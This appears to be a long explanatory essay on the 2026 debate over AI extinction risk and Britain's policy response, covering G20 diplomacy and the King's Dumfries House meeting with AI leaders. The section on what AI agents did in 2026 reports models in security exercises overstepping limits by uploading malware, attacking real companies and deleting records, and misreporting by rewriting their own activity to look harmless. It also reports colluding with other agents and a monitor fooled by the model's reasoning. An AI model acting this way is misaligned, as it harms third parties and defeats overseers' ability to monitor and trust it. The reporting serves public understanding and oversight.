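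But Ball can't refute the warnings by pointing out that we are still here. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the risk of extinction over ten years is 10% or zero. If humanity survives the decade, their confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was likely even at that level of risk.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Ball wrote as though loss of control were only a story. On 9 September, five days before his first essay appeared, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the exercises connected to the internet.

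In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python code. It first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

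Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it could see was a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its view after re-running the model from points partway through the incident. When given more evidence that its surroundings were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was explaining away inconvenient facts and was willing to do damage to finish its task.

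Each model was pursuing the exercise it had been given, with its usual security filters off. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. When it re-created the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. This behaviour therefore does not necessarily get worse as models improve, which weakens predictions of disaster based on such a trend. The newer models' rates are still worryingly high, although the test deliberately provoked bad behaviour.

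A case at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a better test of Mitchell's explanation because the agents' internet access was not an accident. The institute had deliberately allowed it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those runs, out of its 43. In the most serious one, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused.

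Two of the reassuring findings from Anthropic's four cases do not hold here. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

Mitchell is right that people could switch these systems off. AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and the agents did not attack the institute's own systems. But the activity had begun three days earlier. Paying attention is also harder than it sounds. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when researchers removed the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when the monitor could read that reasoning, because it accepted the justifications in it.

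Bad security and bad behaviour by the model are compatible explanations, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both. So did AISI (2026) in October, when its researchers published a fuller investigation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. It found similar results in other companies' models.

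The American security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genies who grant a wish in a way nobody wanted. The name is good because it doesn't imply that the machine has ambitions. In the sum above, the incidents are a reason to raise the second number, the chance of losing control of a very capable system, but they provide almost no evidence about the third. Ball's question to Coxon, whether that is all he has got, is still fair when it comes to extinction.

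### Whether fear pays

Ball thinks alarm can become a way to sell AI, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist whom he also cites, told the BBC much the same in May. *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Tech Policy Lab's summary of the BBC's article, reports that she called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The philosopher LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya both thought the leading companies could use the fear to keep rivals out.

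A company also has a lot to lose by calling its product dangerous, because the warning invites regulation, gives lawyers something to quote after an accident, and makes customers and recruits hesitate. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades denying that their products did harm to protect their profits. Coxon wrote that the fear inside AI companies is "not a marketing stunt", in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If executives do tone down their fears for the press, as he said, they are probably not using those fears to sell their products.

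The commercial explanation probably fits vague predictions much better than incident reports. A company risks little today by warning that a future model might be too powerful, and the warning may make its current model look more impressive. Reporting that the current model deleted a stranger's records is embarrassing. Still, Anthropic did use its report to argue for pacing, and companies sometimes disclose embarrassing things because they expect them to become public.

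Even a proven motive would not show that the warnings are false. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way. The same reasoning applies to Jensen Huang, who has a motive to play down the danger because he sells more chips if people aren't afraid. Motive is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, which is why AISI's report is better evidence than a company's essay.

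### Present harms

Ball wants urgent legislation too, but against fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, breaches of copyright and deepfakes that undermine elections. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* argues that AI in policing and security is also a real threat to civil rights. These harms already have identifiable victims, and people can recognise them without a theory of superintelligence.

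It is harder to say whether talk of extinction has crowded out these everyday harms. Parliament made it a crime in 2025 to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent, two years into the public argument about extinction, so legislators can evidently attend to both. But when ministers gave the AI Security Institute that name the same year, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so a public body with limited staff did put catastrophic risks ahead of some everyday ones. In the same announcement, they also gave it a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse, which are on Ball's list.

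The sceptics' case also weakens Amodei's predictions more than his proposals. If Mitchell is right that OpenAI "did not have proper security measures in place", someone from outside the company should be checking. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall found security specialists who saw no reason to panic but thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight. A person can agree with everything Ball says about the apocalypse and still want independent evaluators inside the companies, though a slowdown is much harder to justify from his premises.

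## The government's position: human control through international agreement

British ministers chose to listen to the AI industry about the future, although Philip Ball wants people to stop deferring to it. On Tuesday 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Louise Haigh said that the government had a "solemn duty" to reduce the risks of AI and must "heed the warnings of those who are at the forefront" of developing it. Chan (2026) reported in *The king and AI* that Haigh saw huge risks to national security and society "if the right guardrails are not put in place", and that she said Britain was ready to work with other countries.

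Amodei had asked for guardrails and a slower pace. Haigh took up only the call for guardrails, as did other ministers for the rest of the year, even after Burnham began to describe the danger much as Amodei had.

### What ministers did before November

The government had worked out much of its position before Amodei published anything. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the escape of OpenAI's agents. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough or whether he was considering legal requirements.

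Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister told Parliament that all the summer's incidents had begun in testing or development. He thought existing security practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". But he reported that the organisations the agents affected had met their own countries' cyber-security standards, so their ordinary defences had not been enough.

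Narayan was more worried about what would come next. AISI's tests showed frontier models reliably finishing longer and longer cyber tasks. Since late 2024 the length had doubled every five months, which is a little more than a fivefold increase per year, and the newest models were ahead of that trend. He warned that if the techniques for controlling AI fell behind, the risk to public safety and national security could be significant. He had £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to help the government respond when AI agents cause harm. He added that no country could address these risks alone.

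Narayan continued to emphasise defence after the calls for a slowdown. At the end of September he told Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, that countries should "harden and build defenses". Stan (2026) reports, in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, that when asked about the warning from a former Anthropic researcher, Narayan agreed that the risks had grown.

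The Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith asked what Britain was doing about international rules for superintelligence. In his reply on 28 September, the Foreign Office minister Lord Wood restated the official position that existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (*Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith and Wood, 2026). A medical regulator, for example, looks at AI that diagnoses patients, and a financial regulator looks at AI that approves loans. This makes sense for products, but it doesn't cover the summer's incidents, which by Narayan's own account happened before there was any ordinary use to regulate.

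On 12 October, Narayan went further, telling MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. Two pilot schemes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments, and he extended the work. Officials had begun planning how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm. He also wanted to explore whether British expertise in computer hardware could help to verify what AI developers say about their systems. He gave this idea one short paragraph, but it could help to check compliance with Amodei's plan.

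In the same statement, Narayan said that ministers had spent weeks talking to the companies and the American government, including at the King's meeting in Scotland, "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The need for these talks suggests that the government wasn't sure it would keep that access. The ministers succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### What Burnham told MPs

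AI was not an obvious priority for Burnham when he took office. The journalist James Ball (2026) wrote in July, in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, that the new prime minister's stated concerns were the cost of living, devolving power to the regions and paying for social care. Burnham had also scattered responsibility for technology across several parts of government. By the end of November he was setting up a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

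Burnham explained why on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of Commons committee chairs that questions the prime minister. Three days earlier, attackers had hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), records him saying that the speed and nature of the activity showed that the attackers had used AI tools. Payments were continuing, and investigators had so far found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

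He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may be because victims have become better at recognising AI's part in an attack or more willing to report it, but reporting habits would have to change a lot to explain all of it.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, asked about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham answered by reading from a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute's directors (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it if development continued on its current course. They were also unsure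 whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

AISI has no commercial interest here, but this is still a judgement about the future, and the directors were careful to say how unsure they were. Burnham's office was less careful in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published the same afternoon. In it, he said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards systems that could build themselves, though he also told the committee that he did not want to alarm anybody.

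The attack on the benefits system and the letter involve different dangers, although Burnham presented both as reasons for a "new conversation about AI". Criminals who use AI to break into a government department are misusing a tool that does what they ask. Recursive self-improvement is dangerous because the system might stop doing what anyone asks. Better cyber defences help a great deal with the first danger but only a little with the second.

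His line in the sand was that people must always remain in control of AI. He put forward four principles as the start of an international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
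- AI is a force for good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies, which is the first of Amodei's three steps. Supporters of open-source AI have reason to object to the last principle. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a longer extract from the transcript, Burnham says that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors", which is hard to reconcile with open-source AI.

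Byrne welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would go along with them. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. If so, the details of independent checking matter a great deal, because readers cannot judge findings that the company has blacked out. A company can have good reasons to redact, such as protecting security measures. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene.

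### Whether ministers backed a slowdown

Neither Narayan, in two statements to Parliament, nor Burnham's office, in its announcement, asked companies to develop AI more slowly. Burnham pressed Amodei and Demis Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, on how concerned they were about the pace of progress. He then asked companies to be transparent and responsible, and to accept AISI's help with evaluation.

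The first of his principles could still lead to a slowdown if governments took it literally. A company would have to wait until it could show that it would notice its system going wrong and be able to step in. But Burnham gave no test for whether a company had met this standard and named nobody to apply one, so any company can say that it already complies.

A government can respond to AISI's warning that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the means to control them by speeding up work on control or by slowing the growth of capabilities. Ministers chose to fund work on control. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use it and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. This is a reasonable choice for Britain, which can pay for its own research but can't order a Californian company to wait.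 Its weakness is the uncertainty the directors identified about whether today's safety methods will work on much stronger systems. Without knowing that, nobody can tell how much research it will take to catch up, or whether there is time to do it.

Others in Britain went further than ministers. Blaise Metreweli, head of the intelligence service MI6, said that testing AI before release should become the norm. On 6 December Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, told the BBC that companies should pause AI training. On the same programme the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

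### The promised AI bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans, ministers said they would seek to establish appropriate legislation. They postponed the bill in 2025, partly, according to press reports, to stay aligned with the new Trump administration, and had still not introduced one by 7 December 2026.

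Ministers' reasons changed during the autumn. Narayan (2026) wrote in a letter to Byrne on 23 September that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A few days later, at Labour's annual conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports Narayan's argument that Britain lacks the data centres and energy to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

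John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on copyrighted material without a licence risks being sued but is unlikely to be committing a crime, and it can train lawfully if it buys licences or uses its own material. The law also applies only to training done in Britain, so if it sends developers abroad, it doesn't protect Britons from what they build there. The picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

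Narayan's argument is also hard to reconcile with his statement to Parliament three weeks earlier, in which he said he wanted Britain to be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI". Either there is no ban on developing such models in Britain, or the ban conflicts with the government's industrial policy.

On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the case for new powers in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, so the criticism did not come only from the opposition. It concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Byrne thought that Burnham's principles echoed many of the committee's own. The two sets of principles match most closely on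 openness and outside checks, and least on compulsion.

| Gap the committee identified | The government's position by 7 December |
|---|---|
| No legal power to obtain access to models | AISI relies on the companies' agreement |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Burnham wants it internationally |
| Safety evidence before release | Reynolds opposes a legal duty to test |
| Compulsory reporting of incidents | Burnham wants developers to report quickly |
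| Power to stop a dangerous system | Not among Burnham's principles |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Not among Burnham's principles |

Ministers have one relevant bill, on cyber security and resilience, which was in the House of Lords in October. It tightens rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan was considering changes to cover near misses and the risk of losing control of AI. But the bill mainly regulates the organisations that an AI system might attack, rather than the companies that build AI. It also did not clearly cover government services. After the attack on the benefits system, ministers promised to review whether it should.

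There had been no progress towards a human rights bill for AI. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for protection against discrimination and invasions of privacy, and for redress when AI harms someone. The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November. People who worry more about present harms than about superintelligence could therefore also complain that their concerns were being neglected.

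### The risk of losing access

Reynolds opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. He told the BBC that "the challenge" would be if Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He also said that no country could pass such a law on its own. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that he also pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China.

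Officials feared that AISI might lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cited. That loss could be serious, because early access lets the institute learn what upcoming models can do. It had recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. A country that could test no models because companies objected to its law would be less safe than one with no law and a good laboratory.

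But the argument assumes that companies would rather leave Britain than obey its rules. Since August 2025, the European Union has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the leading American companies still sell there, although some products have arrived late. Europe is a much bigger market, with about 450 million people to Britain's 69 million, so its experience may not fully apply to Britain. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A modest law close to what companies already do elsewhere would probably not drive them out, but a British limit on how fast they develop AI might.

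Relying on goodwill can also weaken the testing, even if nobody behaves improperly. If AISI's access depends on the companies' consent, its staff have a reason to avoid upsetting them, and ministers have a reason not to give the institute powers that might upset them more.

### What Britain can do with the G20

Ministers proposed an international agreement instead. By 22 September Burnham was planning to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate one, presenting the country as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He promised Labour's conference a "new global code" on AI, and by November he was calling it the Manchester Compact.

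The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. The presidency rotates among members each year. The holder sets the agenda, chairs the meetings of officials, ministers and leaders, invites guest countries and writes the first drafts of the documents members will sign. These powers help the holder get a neglected subject discussed, but the holder can't overrule other members because the G20 works by consensus. The G20 also has no permanent staff or means of enforcing what it agrees.

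G20 leaders also cannot legally ratify an agreement at a summit, because states ratify treaties through their own procedures. A G20 declaration is normally a political promise, so governments would afterwards have to turn the Manchester Compact into a treaty or pass national laws to make it binding. Reynolds objected to Britain acting alone, so he could support a law that other countries were passing too. But Britain would find it easier to persuade other countries to pass one if it had its own draft.

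The G20 has set encouraging precedents. In 2019 its members, including China and the first Trump administration, endorsed principles for trustworthy AI based on the OECD's. In 2021 its leaders backed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies, which many countries then put into law. But the United States never adopted the agreed tax rules, and President Trump declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force there. Frontier AI is even more concentrated in America than multinational business is, so an AI agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading companies.

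The United States has openly opposed international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations in September 2025 that his government would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in South Africa that November, then made cutting regulation a theme of its 2026 G20 presidency. Britain has also been reluctant at times. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, partly because it wanted more clarity about global governance.

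American policy had softened somewhat by the end of 2026, with the hotline to China and the accord that Amodei welcomed. Burnham carefully described his principles as the start of a conversation about global "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase". This framing is sensible diplomacy, but the easiest way to win Washington's agreement is to ask for little, and an agreement on four broad principles might change nothing.

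Chinese officials could also reasonably question whether Britain is a neutral broker, because it is a close American ally, depends on American models and chairs an international network for testing AI that includes the United States and the European Union but not China. But Britain did get both China and the United States to sign the Bletchley declaration, and AISI's technical work would be useful to any government that wanted to check a developer's promises. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said it would publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, where the United States hands over the presidency.

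In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) called 2027 a hugely important year for AI regulation. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about sixfold between Burnham's evidence and the end of 2027. Diplomats would then be negotiating over systems much less capable than those in use by the time their leaders signed an agreement.

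### Investment and independence

Critics can fairly say that the government wants to attract the AI industry and restrain it at the same time. Breese found ministers presenting Britain as a leader in AI safety while struggling to agree how far the rules should go. Narayan replied that Britain would "invest in parallel" in using powerful AI and in understanding and controlling it. Byrne's committee strengthened this argument by saying that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. The two aims are compatible on testing and incident reporting, but they conflict over a slowdown because investors are paying for data centres in the expectation of rapid progress.

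The US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal shows how little control Britain has over the investment side. The two governments signed the non-binding agreement during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. It covered cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, including work between AISI and its American counterpart. American companies announced billions of pounds of investment in Britain at the same time. Washington suspended the deal that December out of frustration over wider trade talks, including disputes about British food standards and a tax on large digital companies.

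This shows that the American government will use technology to put pressure on Britain over other issues, which ministers could take as support for Reynolds. But Washington suspended the deal even though Britain had no AI law and had postponed its bill, refused to sign the Paris declaration and renamed its safety institute. Holding back on regulation may keep American goodwill for a while, but it doesn't guarantee it.

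In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah raised a related concern about Matt Clifford, whom Anthropic had appointed to what she called a global lobbying role. Clifford had advised the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI and written the government's plan for the technology. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, and at that point intended to keep the post. Onwurah saw a "clear conflict of interest", because much of what ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict was too serious for Clifford to manage by recusing himself.

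She did not allege that Clifford had done anything wrong, and governments that want to understand AI need people who have worked in the industry. Clifford's experience of government could also help Anthropic work with regulators. But stepping aside from particular decisions works best when conflicts are rare, and they might be frequent at an agency with so much AI research. The appointment is weak evidence that Anthropic has influenced British policy, and better evidence that Britain draws its advisers from a small group of people whom the companies also want to hire. Officials who hope for such a job later have a reason to treat those companies leniently now.

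## The King's meeting with AI leaders at Dumfries House

Matt Clifford stepped down as chair of ARIA on Monday 7 September, three days after Onwurah wrote her letter. The next day, The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* cited his departure and the suspended technology deal with Washington as signs that Britain's official channels on AI were failing. It said that a private gathering the King was planning in Scotland looked "more like the channel that still functions". This was an exaggeration, since ministers were still talking to the companies and the AI Security Institute was still testing their models. But the article does show that the King was already planning the meeting by 8 September.

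### A plan older than the essay

By 8 September, Politico's Joseph Bambridge had reported that the King would bring about 30 senior figures from the AI industry to Dumfries House later that month. His sources were two people who knew the plans and spoke anonymously because nobody had announced the event. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and Amodei published his essay four days later. The King was therefore not replying to Amodei, and almost certainly not to Coxon either, because it takes weeks to get 30 senior people, including the head of Nvidia, to rural Ayrshire on the same day.

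The essay changed how people read the event. On 13 September, The News International's *King Charles poses as 'neutral convenor' in AI leaders huddle in Scotland* (2026) still presented AI as the latest of the King's global causes, after climate change and water scarcity. A day later, *King Charles to host AI leaders after dire warnings from researchers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CP24, connected the meeting with the warnings in its headline and with the calls for a slowdown in its second sentence. The report was accurate, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the warnings had led to the meeting. Buckingham Palace still described a broader conversation about how AI could benefit society and contribute "to the flourishing of both people and the planet".

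Guests who accepted in August or earlier had agreed to discuss general principles for AI. By the time they arrived, some of them were on opposite sides of a public argument over pacing AI development. Amodei and Altman had backed pacing, Huang and President Trump had rejected it, and China's *Global Times* had called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at Beijing.

### Who was there

Politico's source named only three guests in advance, and none of them would confirm they were attending. Chan reported for the Associated Press on the day that two of the three were at the meeting, and named two other guests. The News International's *Palace releases King Charles message as monarch warns AI leaders* (2026) also listed Anthropic among the companies whose executives heard the King speak, without naming anyone.

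| Guest | Role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | Appears with the King in a press photograph; gave a speech |
| Demis Hassabis | Chair of Google DeepMind | Appears in the same photograph |
| Sarah Friar | Chief financial officer of OpenAI | Chan reports that she was there |
| Kanishka Narayan | Minister for AI | Chan reports that he was there |
| An Anthropic executive | Unknown | The Palace expected one; The News International reports that Anthropic executives were in the audience |
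| Paolo Benanti | Adviser to the Vatican on AI | Politico's source and the *Sunday Times* expected him |

Amodei and Altman, who had started the argument, were probably absent. Chan did not name either of them among the guests, and there is no good reason to think they attended. Amodei had been at a conference in San Francisco two days earlier, but that does not rule him out, because Huang had been there too and still made the journey. Huang, their most prominent opponent in the industry, was at Dumfries House to give a speech. Hassabis came closest to representing the case for slowing down, having said in January that he favoured a slower pace.

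Most of the 30 or so expected guests have not been named, so it is risky to generalise about them. The three named executives all work for American companies or their subsidiaries. None of the named guests is from China, and many people think a slowdown is impossible without China. The organisers did have the contacts to invite Chinese guests. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation recalls that Chinese participants and leading AI researchers attended a discussion it held with the University of California, Berkeley, before the 2023 Bletchley summit.

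### How the talks worked

Four organisations ran the event, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *King Charles to tell AI leaders to keep the technology…*. Charles founded three of them before he became King: The King's Foundation, the King's Trust, which helps young people into work, and the Sustainable Markets Initiative, which encourages companies to pursue environmental goals. The fourth, the Ditchley Foundation, has held private discussions on international affairs at a country house in Oxfordshire since 1962. It organised the meeting and described its role as facilitating in the title of its own account, "His Majesty The King convenes AI leaders; Ditchley facilitates".

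Dumfries House calls the meeting an "AI Summit" in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (D'Cruz, 2026). Narayan is the only minister from any country known to have attended, although "summit" suggests negotiations between governments, as at Bletchley. According to Ditchley, the King had asked the guests to consider whether there was a set of principles they could champion together, so that AI would serve human dignity and benefit societies.

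Ditchley normally holds its discussions under the Ditchley Rule, which the Ditchley Foundation explains in *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), the programme for an earlier conference. People take part in a personal capacity, not as spokespeople for a country or institution. They may use the substance of what they hear, but they may never tell an outsider who said it, even if the remark came over dinner. Ditchley does not record the discussions, and it follows the same rule in any note it publishes.

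It is uncertain whether this rule covered Dumfries House. It did not cover the opening speeches, because reporters quoted the King and Huang by name. The evidence for the rest of the day is indirect. Ditchley says that the principles developed through "further confidential discussions" after September, which implies that the September discussion was also confidential, but it doesn't mention the rule.

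If the rule did apply, an executive could admit that a rival's safety practices were better, or try out a concession that the company's lawyers had not approved, without being quoted. But an executive who attends in a personal capacity promises nothing on the company's behalf, and outsiders cannot hold the company to a remark that may not be attributed. Such a meeting is fine for finding out whether people agree, but much less useful for securing the kind of promise Amodei wanted, which depends on each company being able to check what the others do.

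Privacy also creates a legal problem when the guests are competitors. The competition law from which Amodei had sought a waiver still applies to private meetings. Under that law, it is much safer for rivals to discuss general principles than limits on how fast they develop AI. There is no evidence that anyone at Dumfries House discussed an agreement to hold back products.

The Palace wanted the public to hear about the opening of the meeting, but not the discussion that followed. It gave journalists parts of the King's speech in advance, and *King Charles makes urgent plea to protect humanity* (James, 2026), published by *Hello!* early that morning, had "deeply concerning" in its headline. The Palace later released a message from the King and a group photograph. The public therefore learned more than The Next Web had predicted when it said they might learn only that the meeting had happened.

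### What a constitutional monarch may do

Most of the rules that limit the King are conventions, which politicians and the Palace follow but courts don't enforce. He appoints the prime minister, gives bills his assent and reads out the government's plans to Parliament, but in each case somebody else has made the decision. Ministers answer to Parliament for what he does in public. He stays out of party politics and disputed questions of policy because voters can't remove him if they dislike his views.

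The King is allowed to have opinions. Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist whose book on the constitution still shapes how people describe the monarchy, wrote in 1867 that the sovereign has the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. The King exercises these rights mainly in private, at a regular meeting with the prime minister. If he thinks AI is developing too fast, he can tell Burnham so, but Burnham doesn't have to act on it.

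The King can speak most freely in public where the government has a settled policy. Parliament has committed Britain to net zero emissions by 2050, so he can speak strongly about climate change without opposing his ministers. They still have a say in when and where he speaks. He stayed away from the 2022 United Nations climate conference in Egypt after the Palace and Liz Truss's government agreed that he shouldn't go. He gave a speech at the opening of the next one, in Dubai, with the support of Rishi Sunak's government.

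AI was a more awkward subject. The King could safely talk about control because Louise Haigh had already called for guardrails. But ministers had no policy for or against a slowdown, and the American president had rejected the idea that weekend. If the King had endorsed a slowdown, ministers would have had to adopt his view or disown it, and the US government would have wanted to know which they would do.

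A royal official told Politico that the King would "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate" but would not offer his own views. The official said the King's unique ability as sovereign was to bring senior people together.

These limits also make the King's invitation easier to accept. Huang could attend without seeming to endorse a slowdown because the King wasn't promoting a policy. He might well have declined an invitation from Amodei, and one from a minister would have raised the question of what the minister wanted in return. If the King campaigned openly for one side, he would find it harder to get the other side to come. But he also can't offer contracts or threaten legislation, so he has little to bargain with once his guests arrive.

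James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, said the gathering "would not have been possible" without the King's convening power. Huang's journey from California, in a week when he had plenty of other chances to speak publicly, is some evidence that Arroyo was right, although an organiser can be expected to thank the host, and AI companies had attended the Bletchley summit at a prime minister's invitation.

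### The King and AI before 2026

Charles was less careful as Prince of Wales. He campaigned against genetically modified crops. He also wrote to ministers about subjects from military helicopters to herbal medicine, and the government released those letters in 2015 after a long legal fight. In 2018 he told the BBC that he wouldn't campaign in the same way as king, because he was "not that stupid".

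One of those earlier campaigns is a close precedent for Dumfries House. In 2003 he raised concerns about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. Newspapers connected him with "grey goo", a story in which tiny machines copy themselves until they consume the planet, although he later said he had never used the phrase. Within months the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their 2004 report found no evidence that such machines were coming in the foreseeable future, but it also found that too little was known about whether tiny particles were toxic, and it recommended tighter rules. Specialists had used the attention drawn by a frightening story to address a duller but real problem. Philip Ball might hope for the same outcome with AI, though the AI incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence of danger than anyone had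 for grey goo.

The King's first major statement on AI was his video message to the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to Fox News' *King Charles III addresses Bletchley Park AI summit* (2023), he compared the technology to fire, electricity and the splitting of the atom. He hoped it might help cure cancer and bring limitless clean energy. But he said there was a "clear imperative" to keep it safe and secure, and asked countries to address the risks with "urgency, unity and collective strength". The Independent reported that he thanked the delegates for laying the foundation for a consensus.

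That message raised little constitutional difficulty, because the government had organised the summit, the countries there had just agreed a declaration making much the same points, and almost nobody in the industry would have disagreed with the King. He also addressed it mainly to governments. At Dumfries House, by contrast, he spoke to the companies at his own event, in the middle of a dispute.

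The King had got to know some of the people involved before the Dumfries House meeting. Huang and Altman were guests at the Windsor Castle banquet for President Trump in September 2025. That November, the King presented an engineering prize to Huang and other pioneers of modern AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hinton and LeCun strongly disagree about how dangerous AI is. The King also gave Huang a copy of his Bletchley speech.

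The King and Huang met again in Washington in April 2026, during the King's state visit. Hiru News' *King Charles meets with US tech leaders* reports that the meeting was about the difficulty new companies from universities have in raising money, which the King called a "terrible valley of death". Huang talked about opportunities in AI and robotics. The Next Web overstates the meeting by counting it among the occasions on which the King had used his convening power on AI. By September the King had met Huang several times, but mostly on occasions when neither had any reason to raise a difficult subject.

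### What the King said

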